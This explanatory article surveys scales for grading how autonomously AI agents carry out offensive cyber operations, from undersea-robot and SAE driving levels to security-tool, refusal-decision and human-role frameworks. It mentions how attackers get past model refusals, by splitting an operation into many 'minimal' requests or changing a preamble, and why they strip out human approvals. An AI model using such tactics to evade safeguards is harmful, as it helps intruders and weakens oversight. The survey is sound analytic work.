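# Autonomy levels for AI in offensive cyber operations

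## Offensive cyber operations and the older scales of automation

An offensive cyber operation aims to gain access to, take data from or disrupt a computer system without its owner's consent. The term also covers authorised imitations of such attacks, which companies buy to find their own weaknesses. AI models can do part of this work, and sometimes most of it. An autonomy level is a named or numbered grade for how the AI and people divide an operation's work and decisions. Researchers, AI developers and governments have written several scales of such levels, and the scales take much of their vocabulary from older work on undersea robots and self-driving cars.

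A freight company might pay a security tester to find out whether an outsider could reach its customer records. She first learns which of the company's systems are reachable from the internet (reconnaissance), then gets into one of them (gaining access), works her way from that machine to the one that holds the records (moving through the network), and copies a harmless file that the company left there for her to take as proof (taking data). Other analysts would divide the same job into more than these four phases, some into more than a dozen, so the number of phases an AI is said to have completed depends on how the job is divided.

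Suppose the tester uses a language model only as an adviser. She describes what she sees on the freight company's network, and the model suggests a next step. She decides whether the suggestion makes sense and types every command herself.

A model can use tools through a harness, the software that passes the model's output to programs that can act on a network and feeds the results back. (Other writers call this software "scaffolding" or "orchestration".) The harness also supplies memory, instructions and sometimes a plan written by people. A model that runs in such a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again, is an agent. The tester can work alongside the agent, handing work back and forth throughout the day. The agent sorts through the reconnaissance and tries some routes in, while the tester takes the routes that need judgement.

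She can also supervise while the agent carries the operation through all four phases, stopping before each new machine to wait for her approval. Each stop is a human decision point, a moment when the operation waits for a person to choose, approve or correct something. Or she can leave the agent unassisted. She enters the goal and the company's limits, goes home, and reads the outcome in the morning.

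These four degrees of involvement can be hard to tell apart in practice. A supervising tester might approve forty requests in a row without reading them, in which case the agent acted much as it would have alone. An unassisted agent might follow a detailed plan in its harness that fixes the order of the phases and the response to each likely obstacle, in which case people made many of the decisions in advance. To mark this difference, sources usually speak of automation when a machine carries out predefined steps without a person, and of autonomy when it chooses and adapts the steps itself, though not all of them keep the two words apart. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) makes a similar distinction, describing an autonomous system as one that can formulate several courses of action and select one of them to reach the objectives that people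 prescribed.

### Ten steps for undersea machines

Engineers faced the problem long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. The report introduced a ten-step scale that later writers on automation have copied, adapted and argued over.

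At step one of the scale, a person makes every decision. At step two the computer lays out the options, at step three it narrows them, and at step four it suggests a single action, which the person may ignore. At step five the computer carries out its choice if the person approves, and at step six it goes ahead unless the person objects in time. From step seven upwards the computer acts without waiting for the person. It always reports afterwards at step seven, only on request at step eight, and only if it judges that a report is due at step nine. At step ten the computer makes every decision without the person.

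Much of the freight job fits the scale. The adviser is somewhere between steps two and four, and the agent that waits for approval is at step five. If the tester changed one setting so that the agent paused for a minute and then proceeded, it would move to step six. She would still read the same requests, but the agent would act unless she objected within that minute. The agent that reports in the morning is at step seven.

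The tester who works alongside the agent has no single place on the scale, because the two of them divided the job by task and each task has its own level. The ten-step scale has this problem whenever someone applies it to a long activity, because it describes a single decision and an intrusion involves hundreds.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the single scale with separate levels for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A system therefore has a profile of four levels. One agent might gather and analyse everything by itself, propose a decision, and leave the action to the tester. A fixed script has nearly the opposite profile, because it acts without help but decides nothing. Each phase of an operation can involve several functions, since reconnaissance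 requires some deciding and taking data requires some analysis. A full description of the freight job would therefore need sixteen entries, one for each function in each of the four phases. A single number compresses all of them, which is one reason critics object to numbered levels.

The older work on levels of automation focused on the human operator. Parasuraman and colleagues offered a basis for deciding which functions a designer should automate and how far, and they thought the choice important because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had already described a growing class of jobs in which operators carry very high responsibility and have very little to do. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experiment on a dynamic control task,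 explored levels between manual and fully automatic control, on the idea that operators who keep part of the work stay aware of the situation and cope better when they have to step in.

Cyber scales, unlike the older scales, are mostly meant to measure how far a machine can get without people. The machine is often used by an adversary, whose workload the scale has no need to consider. But the older research still gives users of cyber scales reason to treat a supervisor's presence as weak evidence that the supervisor contributed anything.

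### Six levels for cars, and who takes over

Most readers will know the scale for driving. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, has six levels. SAE, an association of engineers, first issued it in 2014.

| Level | What the system does | Who takes over on failure | Where the level holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | No sustained part of the driving | The driver | Not applicable |
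| 1, driver assistance | Steering or speed | The driver, who supervises throughout | Limited conditions |
| 2, partial automation | Steering and speed | The driver, who supervises throughout | Limited conditions |
| 3, conditional automation | All of the driving | A person who must respond to an alert | Limited conditions |
| 4, high automation | All of the driving | The system | Limited conditions |
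| 5, full automation | All of the driving | The system | Wherever a person could drive |

Levels 3 and 4 differ only in the third column. Under the joint edition by ISO and SAE International (2021), which is technically equivalent to J3016, a Level 3 system that fails or reaches the edge of its conditions asks a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person does so. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a stable stop by itself. Some Level 3 systems can do that too, for instance when the road has an empty shoulder, but they remain at Level 3 because the grade is a guarantee and they cannot do it every time. By the same standard, an agent that finished the freight job alone on Monday but needed the tester's help from Tuesday to Friday would not earn the higher level.

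The idea of a takeover applies less neatly to hacking, although at least one cyber scheme adapts the driving levels directly. A Level 4 car that pulls over and parks has done what its level requires, even though its passengers have not arrived. An agent that gets stuck and stops has failed at the operation, even if the outcome is safe for the target, because people who grade intrusions usually care about whether the agent reached its goal.

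The last column of the table holds what SAE calls the operational design domain, the conditions for which the designers built the system. An earlier edition, SAE's *J3016* (2016), gives as examples a system that works only on a particular military base, only below 25 miles per hour, or only in daylight. It calls a level together with its domain a "usage specification", such as Level 4 in designated urban centres. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), a standard for describing such domains, confirms that the domain is unlimited at Level 5. For a cyber operation, the corresponding conditions are the targets, defences and tools for which a claimed level holds. An agent that works unassisted on a small, undefended test network has shown that level for that sort of network, but the level number alone doesn't indicate whether the agent would keep it against a company with a security team on watch.

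Some of SAE's smaller rulings turn out to be just as useful for hacking:

- The level describes the role that the design assigns to a person, whatever the person actually does. A driver who neglects the road while a Level 1 feature is on still has the role of driver. On this reading the tester who approved forty requests unread was supervising. Someone who graded the same night by her real contribution would call the agent unassisted, and could defend that too.
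- Choosing the destination is no part of the driving task. A Level 5 car goes where someone sends it. If cyber scales followed this rule, an agent could reach the top grade although a person picked the target.
- Reacting to events is a condition for any level above 0. The 2016 edition leaves ordinary cruise control at Level 0 because it holds a speed and does not respond to anything outside. A script that runs the same scan every night is in the same position.

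ISO and SAE International also list "autonomous" and "self-driving" as deprecated terms and use "driving automation" throughout. The main term in the cyber literature, by contrast, is "autonomy".

People also still have a role at the top of the driving scale. AVSC (2026), an industry consortium for automated-vehicle safety, published guidance on training the remote assistants who support Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles. SAE has also replaced the short names of the levels, apparently because they caused confusion. According to a standards reseller's catalogue entry, SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the September revision, describes Level 4 as automated driving "under defined conditions, with human driving not needed to mitigate risk", where the 2021 edition had "High Driving Automation". Even the new wording is no substitute for the definitions,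 according to the entry.

### What the author of a scale has to choose

Anyone who writes a scale chooses what to grade, what to measure, and where to divide the levels, whether or not they state these choices.

In driving, a level applies to the feature in use at the moment. One car can have a Level 1 feature and a Level 3 feature, and its level changes when the driver switches between them. In hacking, a level could apply to the model, the tool (a model together with its harness) or the operation, and their levels can easily differ. The same model may only give advice in a chat window but run for hours in a good harness, and the same tool may work alone for one customer and under constant supervision for another.

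In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues graded the tool itself, without running it. They read the code of ten applications built on AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. AutoGen has a setting for whether an agent consults a person after every step, only about when to stop, or never, so part of an application's autonomy can be determined from its code. The method is inexpensive and carries no risk of harm during the test, which is an advantage when the agent is designed to break into computer systems. However, it misses anything that appears only when the agent runs, including how closely the user pays attention.

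Deciding what to measure is harder. Cihon and colleagues scored five attributes under two headings. Impact covers the actions an agent can take and the environment it can reach. Oversight covers how freely the agents in a system interact, how often they consult a person, and how well a user can see what they are doing. Other scales count the tasks the AI completes or the times a person steps in. Counting interventions is flawed because it gives each one the same weight. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click. They suspect that the answer depends on which actions need approval. In the freight job, one decision to enter the records server may well matter more than thirty decisions about the order in which to examine machines.

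The paper shows how hard it is to apply even three broad grades (lower, middle, higher) consistently. Three raters scored the ten applications, with an overall agreement of 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was a respectable 0.65 on how the agents consult people, but only 0.30 on what actions an agent could take. The sample is small and none of the applications was specific to hacking, but the raters had the full source code, which is much more than an investigator has with a victim's partial logs.

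The boundaries between levels also matter more once rules refer to them. *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (Global Times) reports that from July 2027 cars with Level 3 and Level 4 systems must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person. *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* (City News Service) reports that carmakers will bear some of the legal responsibility at those levels. It also says firms had advertised "L2.9 smart driving", a level that does not exist. The label let a firm hint at Level 3 while the driver still took the blame for a crash.

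### Who uses the grades

A company that buys a security tool wants to know how much staff time the tool will need and what it does when something goes wrong on a live network. It needs a grade for the tool under conditions like those on the company's own network. SAE's approach suits this well because it defines the role designed for the staff, a rule for when they take over, and the domain the grade covers. The buyer also has reason to be wary of the number in a brochure, as "L2.9" illustrates.

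AI developers grade models, usually before release, to decide on safeguards. Many have safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger added protection. The relevant measure is the most a model could do in a capable harness, since a developer cannot know which harness an attacker will build. Whether a typical user would supervise the model hardly matters for this purpose.

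Governments assessing threats care about what criminal groups and other states can do with AI this year and over the next few years. A level below full autonomy may worry them most. An agent that still needs an expert at every step can make a state's hackers considerably more capable, an effect called uplift, and one that needs no expert could allow people without hacking skills to carry out attacks.

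Incident analysts study a single operation after it has ended. They want to know who did what, partly to defend against the next attempt and partly because responsibility may depend on it. Cihon and colleagues name accountability and liability among the main reasons to measure autonomy. Analysts often work from the victim's side, where an agent and a fast human with good scripts can leave similar traces. From there, they cannot directly observe any decision points on the attacker's side.

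## Scales that count the tasks the AI performs

An analyst who cannot see an attacker's decision points may still be able to work out which tasks the AI performed, and some scales are based almost entirely on those tasks. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) adapts SAE's driving levels to security tools in a table of six levels and four tasks. Mayoral-Vilches is a roboticist at Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that builds one of the tools in the table.

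The four tasks are planning (working out how to test or secure a system), scanning (finding its weaknesses), exploiting (using them) and mitigating (applying countermeasures). A tick means an AI system at that level performs the task autonomously.

| Level | Name | Plan | Scan | Exploit | Mitigate | Tools placed there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tools | – | – | – | – | None ("impossible in practice") |
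| 1 | Manual | – | – | – | – | Metasploit |
| 2 | LLM-assisted | ✓ | – | – | – | PentestGPT |
| 3 | Semi-automated | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | AutoPT, VulnBot |
| 4 | Cybersecurity AIs | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | CAI |
| 5 | Autonomous | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | None (aspirational) |

Level 0 is a professional working without tools. Mayoral-Vilches includes it for completeness and doubts that anyone works there, since even typing a command takes a terminal. At Level 1 the professional has tools such as Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attack programs, which execute commands but don't suggest what to do next. At Level 2 a language model helps with the planning. PentestGPT can propose an attack strategy and write code, but a person carries out every action.

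Level 3 is the first level at which the system acts by itself. AutoPT and VulnBot can run a complete attack sequence in a well-defined scenario, but a person must handle unexpected cases, check the results and decide on countermeasures. Level 4 covers a whole security assessment with minimal human intervention. Its only example is Cybersecurity AI (CAI), an open-source framework from Alias Robotics that divides the work among several specialised agents. A Level 5 system would handle every task under all conditions without a person. Mayoral-Vilches knew of no such system and thought the level might stay theoretical.

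### What the ticks leave out

The six levels have only four different patterns of ticks. Levels 0 and 1 both have no ticks, which matters little if nobody works at Level 0. Two of the higher levels also share a pattern, which is a more serious problem.

Levels 3 and 4 differ only in mitigation. Mitigation is a defender's task, which makes some sense as a criterion for commercial products, because a company that pays for a break-in also wants to know how to repair the damage, but a criminal has little reason to do it. An agent that robbed the freight company entirely unsupervised would have the first three ticks and stay at Level 3, the same level as tools that call for help whenever something unexpected happens. If its maker added a module that drafts repair advice, the agent would move up to Level 4 even though it was no better at attacking.

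Levels 4 and 5 have identical ticks in the table, and only the written descriptions distinguish them. A Level 4 system works in certain security scenarios and still requires human oversight, while a Level 5 system is not limited to certain scenarios and requires no oversight. The table has no columns for operating conditions or the human role.

The criterion for a tick is also unclear. Mayoral-Vilches writes in one place that CAI suggests mitigations and in another that it performs them. If a suggestion is enough, then PentestGPT, which suggests attacks and writes code for them, arguably deserves a tick for exploiting. If only doing the task counts, CAI might belong at Level 3. Even PentestGPT's single tick, for planning, covers a task it shared with its users. Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* that these users corrected the strategy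 and typed the commands.

The levels also add tasks in a fixed order, which real tools don't have to follow. A traditional vulnerability scanner that runs every night scans without planning, but no row of the table has a tick for scanning and none for planning. Mayoral-Vilches puts such scanners in the lower levels, where they get no tick for scanning, the only task they perform. He could reply that a tick requires autonomy and that the scanner only follows rules. But then the grader would have to decide whether a tool is autonomous before filling in the table, which was supposed to help with that decision.

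For offensive operations, the choice of tasks is also a problem. Two of the four phases of the freight job, moving through the network and taking data, have no column of their own. An agent that stops after getting into the first machine can therefore get the same ticks as one that steals the customer records.

A tick also doesn't indicate how well a system does the task. In the 2026 paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared CAI with human experts on 54 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver has to find hidden text. CAI was 938 times faster on the forensics puzzles but took more than twice as long as the humans on cryptography. It was 799 times faster on the challenges rated "Very Easy" and slower than the humans on the hardest ones. In 44 tests on simulated networks, the group also gave an agent a strategy computed with game theory, and its success rate rose from 20.0%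 to 42.9%, though it would have received a tick for planning with or without that strategy.

### Automation, autonomy and XBOW

Mayoral-Vilches's main complaint is that security companies sell automated products as autonomous ones, and that customers who believe the claim will stop checking the products' work when checking matters most.

He draws the usual line between the two words, but takes it from robotics. An assembly-line robot that makes the same weld thousands of times is automated, while an autonomous system has to handle situations that its designers never programmed. He adds that automation can cope with complicated surroundings too, so the test is whether the system adapts. (He also asks for choices based on "understanding, not just pattern matching", which nobody could check from a log.)

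Mayoral-Vilches contrasts an older web scanner, which crawls a site and flags whatever matches a known signature, with an AI agent that can decide which parts of the site seem promising, write its own attack program and interpret the outcome. The agent is autonomous by his test of adaptation. Yet he classes such agents at Levels 3 and 4 and concludes that they are "not true autonomy", because people still oversee them.

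He uses the word for two properties, whether the system adapts and whether it works without people. A nightly scan runs unattended but doesn't adapt, while the freight tester's supervised agent adapts all day and still needs her approval. Ranking both systems on one scale requires a rule for which property counts more, and the six levels don't include one.

The dispute over XBOW arises from the same ambiguity. XBOW, made by a company of the same name, is an AI penetration tester, a system that carries out authorised break-ins. In 2025 it reached first place in the US ranking of HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws. In *The Road to Top 1*, the company describes the product as "fully autonomous" and says that it "requires no human input". The company also says in the post that its security team reviewed the findings before submitting them, to comply with HackerOne's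 policy on automated tools.

Mayoral-Vilches argues that the review disproves the claim, because the people who had to vet the reports were part of the system. He holds that any point where a person can veto something rules out Level 5. He also argues that XBOW's staff wrote the instructions, built the tools and guided the logic that the AI follows, which makes the AI "a powerful assistant, not an autonomous hacker".

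The second argument is too broad, because every agent has designers, and a Level 5 car would have them too. If their work counted as human involvement, no machine could reach the top of any scale.

The argument from the review is better, but its strength depends on what the grade is for. The staff read the reports after XBOW had found and tested the flaws, and an intruder, who has no platform policy to satisfy, could skip that step. The review therefore matters little to someone who wants to know how far such a system could get against a target, but it matters a lot to a customer who reads "no human input" and plans to do without a security team, which is the customer Mayoral-Vilches is worried about.

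It is hard to tell how much the reviewers contributed, because XBOW's post gives no count of the findings that staff discarded before submission. Of the nearly 1,060 reports XBOW submitted, companies had resolved 130 and accepted another 303 for handling, while 208 were duplicates, 209 were "informative" and 36 did not apply. XBOW explains that many of the informative reports came from programmes that exclude certain kinds of flaw. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the post's claim that the programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue.

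XBOW automated much of the checking with what it calls validators, programs that test whether a suspected flaw is real, for instance by opening the page in a browser to see whether the injected code runs. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW credits the success to fixed checks like these rather than to language models, although the company's post says that some validators do use a language model. Mayoral-Vilches dismisses the validators as scripted tests that "cannot arbitrate novel edge cases". He is right that they are not evidence of strategic reasoning, but they took over a task that a person would otherwise have done, which ought to raise the grade on a scale that counts tasks.

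Before the hacking began, XBOW's staff also helped sort out, partly by hand, which targets each company allowed, and built a system for scoring the most promising ones. One company removed XBOW from its programme because its rules did not allow automatic scanners. Practitioners in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting* stressed that running an AI bug hunter still takes some human input. None of the four columns covers choosing a target or reading its rules, unless these count as planning.

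Mayoral-Vilches gives XBOW more than one grade. In his table of objections, he says that a system requiring human clicks can reach Level 3 at most, but in his conclusion he places XBOW and CAI at "Levels 3-4". Whether an approval should lower a level at all is a question for scales built around the human role. In August 2025, XBOW still described its product as "our autonomous AI pen-tester" (Waisman, 2025, *XBOW on HackerOne*).

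### The same numbers with driving names

A second version of the six levels soon appeared in *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025), a guide to using CAI. The guide reprints the tick table almost unchanged and adds a list of levels below it. The list has the same numbers, but its names are close to SAE's and its examples come from defence.

| Level | Name in the tick table | Name in the list | What the list describes |
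|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tools | No automation | People do everything with conventional tools |
| 1 | Manual | Assistance | AI filters alerts and spots simple patterns |
| 2 | LLM-assisted | Partial automation | AI scans for weaknesses or checks compliance under supervision |
| 3 | Semi-automated | Conditional automation | AI sorts incidents or hunts for threats within set limits |
| 4 | Cybersecurity AIs | High automation | AI handles complex situations and makes tactical decisions |
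| 5 | Autonomous | Full autonomy | AI works completely independently (theoretical) |

The two versions disagree about ordinary cases. A tester who uses Metasploit and no AI is at Level 1 in the tick table but at Level 0 in the list. Level 0 is impossible in the table, but in the list it includes conventional tools. An AI that scans for weaknesses under supervision is at Level 2 in the list, although scanning first gets a tick at Level 3 in the table. The list doesn't include exploiting, so anyone using it to grade an attack has to guess which defensive task is comparable.

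In *CAI Fluency*, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also group the levels into three ways of working with AI: automation (Levels 0 to 2), augmentation (2 to 4) and agency (4 to 5). Levels 2 and 4 each belong to two groups, and automation includes the level named "No automation". A diagram gives the "CAI autonomous system" as an example of agency. A later chapter returns to the original names and describes CAI as semi-autonomous, with a person able to interrupt it at any moment. "Level 2", cited from this guide without explanation, could therefore mean either an adviser that never touches the target or a scanner that probes it.

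### Whose tools, and when

Mayoral-Vilches competes in the field he grades. CAI is the only tool at Level 4 in his table, and he also co-wrote the original PentestGPT paper, so he worked on two of the five tools the table names. *CAI Fluency* lists XBOW among the closed-source products that it says are not alternatives to CAI. He is open about his connection to CAI, and he calls CAI semi-autonomous because complex scenarios still need human insight. His case against XBOW also relies mostly on XBOW's own words, which anyone can look up. His placements deserve more caution than the quotations because he made them himself and the paper describes no second rater.

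They also describe the situation in mid-2025. According to the 2026 paper by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, by January 2026 PentestGPT had become an agentic tool that can carry out tasks without human intervention, which would take it out of Level 2. The paper also presents CAI as working end to end "without human intervention", with optional human oversight. Part of this change may be in how CAI is described, because the supporting benchmark results come from the group's earlier work on it. The paper repeats the warning about confusing automation with autonomy, and adds that autonomy is a property of a whole system and that swapping in a language model does not make a system autonomous.

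*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that research prototypes had matched junior penetration testers and that Amazon's cloud division began selling an autonomous penetration-testing service in March 2026. Neither development amounts to Level 5, which requires success under all conditions, but the June 2025 table is no longer a reliable guide to where today's tools stand.

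### Grading one request by the work it saves

A developer deciding whether its model should answer a question must judge from the request alone, before the model has performed any tasks. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes five measures for that decision. Most of the team works at Irregular, a security company, and the UK AI Security Institute paid for part of the research. One measure, Offensive Action Contribution, is the share of an attack that the model would take over if it fully complied.

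The paper illustrates the four categories with a single request that grows at each step.

| Category | What the model contributes | Example request |
|---|---|---|
| None or almost no contribution | Nothing, or next to nothing, of use in an attack | Check a private codebase for syntax errors |
| Minimal contribution | Basic information or tools, but no core part of the attack | Check it for common security flaws |
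| Meaningful contribution | The main technical work, with further steps remaining | Also write an exploit for any flaw found |
| Full or near-full automation | The whole process, or all but minimal user involvement | Also find targets and run the exploit against them |

The raters judge the AI's share by how much work remains for the user, not only by how many steps remain. Suppose the freight job takes a human tester forty hours: one for reconnaissance, thirty for gaining access, eight for moving through the network and one for copying the file. A model that handles the first and last phases has done half of the phases but 5% of the hours, while a model that only gains access has done a quarter of the phases but 75% of the hours. The first model would score higher on a count of completed phases, but the second would score higher on Offensive Action Contribution and would surely be more useful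 to an attacker.

Hours are only a stand-in for workload here, because the paper has no formula for it and relies on expert judgement. Linder and colleagues report only minor disagreements among their experts about this measure, but give no figure. Where an action could serve several kinds of attack, the rater takes the highest reasonable contribution. The rater also ignores the user's stated purpose. The team had found that three leading models refused a request and then complied with an otherwise identical one with a different preamble.

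An AI can do a large share of a task without posing a large danger. The experts graded two near-identical requests for help making software start automatically, one for a Windows computer and one for a Cisco network device. They rated both "meaningful contribution" but scored the Cisco request higher on risk and on the expertise involved. To estimate how much a model raises an attacker's chances, the framework combines the contribution with technical complexity, because doing most of an easy job helps an attacker less than doing most of a hard one.

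A more basic limit of Offensive Action Contribution as a measure of autonomy is that a request for guidance or code can get the same label as a request to carry out the action. Linder and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest the difference as a possible extra measure. Ignoring the difference may be tolerable for refusals, but it is central to an autonomy level because a tester who receives a finished exploit still decides whether, when and against what to use it. Some of the paper's worked examples use a label, "Primary execution", that is not one of the four categories. The paper applies it both to a request to write a script that looks for cloud misconfigurations and to a request to log in to a cluster and deploy cryptomining software.

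The threshold for the top category is also low. Its example ends when the exploit runs against the targets, which the paper describes as facilitating "a major part" of an attack. Someone using that example to grade the freight job could call it nearly fully automated before the agent had reached the records.

Another problem is that an attacker can divide an operation into dozens of requests that each deserve the label "minimal" and still get most of the work done. Linder and colleagues admit this several times and cite GTG-1002, an AI-assisted espionage campaign reported in 2025, as an example. They call grading by the request "necessary but not sufficient" and want developers to add checks that look across a user's whole history. The categories themselves provide no way to add up the requests, because Linder and colleagues don't specify how many minimal contributions make a meaningful one.

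Evidence from actual misuse suggests that both ways of counting will become less informative. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analyzed how attackers use AI and found that working across the whole attack chain no longer distinguishes the most skilled attackers. The highest-risk users still stood out by the techniques they asked for, but Anthropic expects that signal to fade too as AI-enabled techniques spread and better harnesses let attacks run with more autonomy.

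### Scales since then

Newer scales rely less on lists of tasks. In their 2026 paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues replace the six levels with three stages, in which the human goes from actor to operator to supervisor while the AI goes from adviser to executor to "strategic actor". The second stage is still defined by a task, since it begins when the AI runs the tools itself, but the third depends on the quality of the AI's strategy, which was not part of the six-level scale's task checklist.

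Companies that sell security products have their own scales. Invicti's *What are the 5 maturity levels of AI pentesting* places the shift from automation to autonomy at Level 4 of five, where a system stops following predefined scripts and pursues a goal. Mayoral-Vilches, however, concludes that a Level 4 system is still automated rather than autonomous. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* uses another scale for malicious software and puts most cases observed so far at Levels 1 to 3, from "Experimenting" to "Optimizing". Readers therefore need to know which scale a sales brochure or threat report is using to interpret a "Level 4" rating.

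The *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* from OWASP, a software security foundation, sets requirements for autonomous testing platforms. It is at an early stage; OWASP last updated version 0.1.0 in April 2026. Astra's *How to Evaluate Autonomous Penetration Testing Security Vendors in 2026* lists the standard's four levels as assisted, semi-autonomous, supervised autonomous and fully autonomous, and adds that no platform should skip a level. The level names do not mention tasks such as scanning and exploiting, and the third refers to supervision instead.

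## Scales that describe the human's role

The best-known labels for supervision come from debates about weapons. A person is in the loop if the system must wait for their decision before acting, on the loop if it acts by itself while they watch and can step in, and out of the loop if it acts without them. Wettstein's MIT thesis, *Policy and Technical Recommendations for Integrating Autonomy into Military Offensive Cyberspace Operations* (2025), calls these arrangements semi-autonomous, supervised autonomous and fully autonomous.

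In the freight job, the tester is in the loop if the agent finds a way into the records server and waits for her approval before entering. She is on the loop if the agent goes straight in while she watches its actions on a screen, ready to halt it. People were out of the loop in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA in which programs had to repair flaws in their own software and exploit flaws in their opponents'. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, the programs had to do this without human intervention once running. The winner, Mayhem, decided by itself which flaws to patch, which teams to attack and how to divide its resources.

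The labels don't specify which decision the person takes part in. If a tester approves a list of target machines and then leaves, she is in the loop for the choice of targets and out of it for the hundreds of decisions that follow. Being on the loop also requires enough time to react. A tester who needs ten seconds to understand an action can't stop it if the agent completes it in one. The Australian Army Research Centre warns that autonomous cyber tools work so fast that people may struggle to intervene when the software misbehaves.

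Approvals also slow an operation. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that a system that waits for a person's decision runs at human speed, and that an adversary who removes that step could be orders of magnitude faster. Attackers therefore have a reason to remove approvals, and they have fewer reasons than hired testers to keep them.

Wettstein built an interface for each of the three arrangements and connected them all to the same autonomous cyber system in CybORG, a simulated network for research. The work is only a proof of concept, but it shows that the human's role can change while the system stays the same.

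### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers meant it to operate without the user's involvement. They name each level of their scale after the role that remains for the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | The freight job at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help | The tester runs the test and has the agent summarise what she finds |
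| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can edit the agent's output or take over | They divide the machines between them, and she takes over one where the agent is stuck |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback, preferences and direction, but may have no way to take over | The agent runs the test and asks her which systems matter most to the company |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck, lacks a password or needs a consequential action signed off | The agent asks her only before it enters the records server |
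| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs and can shut the agent down, but has no other control | The agent continues until it has the file or she switches it off |

Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels with a harmless request, in which a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. They keep the request, the model, its tools and the computer the same at every level and change only how the agent deals with the user. At Level 3, the agent might ask what the user wants from the report. At Level 4, it chooses a format itself and asks for confirmation. Similarly, a hacking agent that asked "Which server should I try next?" would be at Level 3, while one that asked "May I enter this server?" would be at Level 4.

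The five roles correspond only loosely to the three loop labels. Operators, collaborators, consultants and approvers all make decisions that the agent waits for, so all four can be in the loop. The person on the loop is harder to place. If the freight tester can only watch and press a stop button, she is an observer, and the agent is at Level 5. In Wettstein's vocabulary, the same arrangement would fall in the middle, as supervised autonomy.

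Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. In a hacking tool where one agent plans and directs several others, an agent that asks the planner for approval is at Level 4 even if no person is supervising. To find out how much people contributed, a grader has to look at the planner's relationship with its own user.

### Autonomy as a design decision

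Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability and the environment it works in. An agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy even if it does well on difficult tests, while a much weaker agent can have high autonomy on simple tasks. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out intentions, which depends partly on the available tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but works unsupervised all day has high autonomy and low agency. Readers can infer little about whether an agent adapts from its autonomy in this sense, whereas Mayoral-Vilches uses adaptation to distinguish autonomy from automation.

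Other researchers treat autonomy as an ability. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, describes it as the "capacity to operate without external guidance". By that definition, the freight agent that stops for permission is as autonomous as one that doesn't, if it could have finished without the tester.

The design view suits a buyer of security tools better than someone judging what an attacker could do with a model, because whoever controls the harness can often remove the approval step. Feng and colleagues make a related criticism of AI developers' safety frameworks, which rely on whether a system completes a task autonomously. They argue that a Level 4 agent that fails alone but succeeds once the user gives a simple approval is about as risky as a Level 5 agent that succeeds by itself.

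They also propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. Changing any of these could invalidate the certificate. A certificate might help the freight company choose a product, but an intruder has no reason to apply for one.

The levels are defined by the role a designer gives the user, but the proposed test also measures how much help the agent needs, which makes autonomy harder to separate from capability. Testers first run the agent without a user, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it gets Level 5. Otherwise they add approvals, then consultation, then closer collaboration until the agent passes, and they grade it by the involvement it needed. An agent that never asks the user for anything but fails half its tasks would get a lower level than its design implies.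 A better model could raise that level even if the developer didn't change the approval settings.

### Three ways to use a model

Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025), in *OCCULT*, set out a framework for testing how much a language model could add to offensive cyber operations. They work at MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. The security news site GBHackers reports that the framework sorts tests by the hacking skills involved, the reasoning involved, and the way someone uses the model. It lists three uses:

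- As a knowledge assistant, the model answers questions and a person carries out the operation.
- In co-orchestration, the model works together with other tools.
- In autonomous use, the model operates by itself.

Co-orchestration resembles the role of Feng and colleagues' collaborator, except that in this account the model's partner is software rather than a person. A model could share the work with an attack-simulation program while a tester approves every step, or while nobody watches. The three uses therefore don't form a scale of human involvement, although the first and last look like the ends of one.

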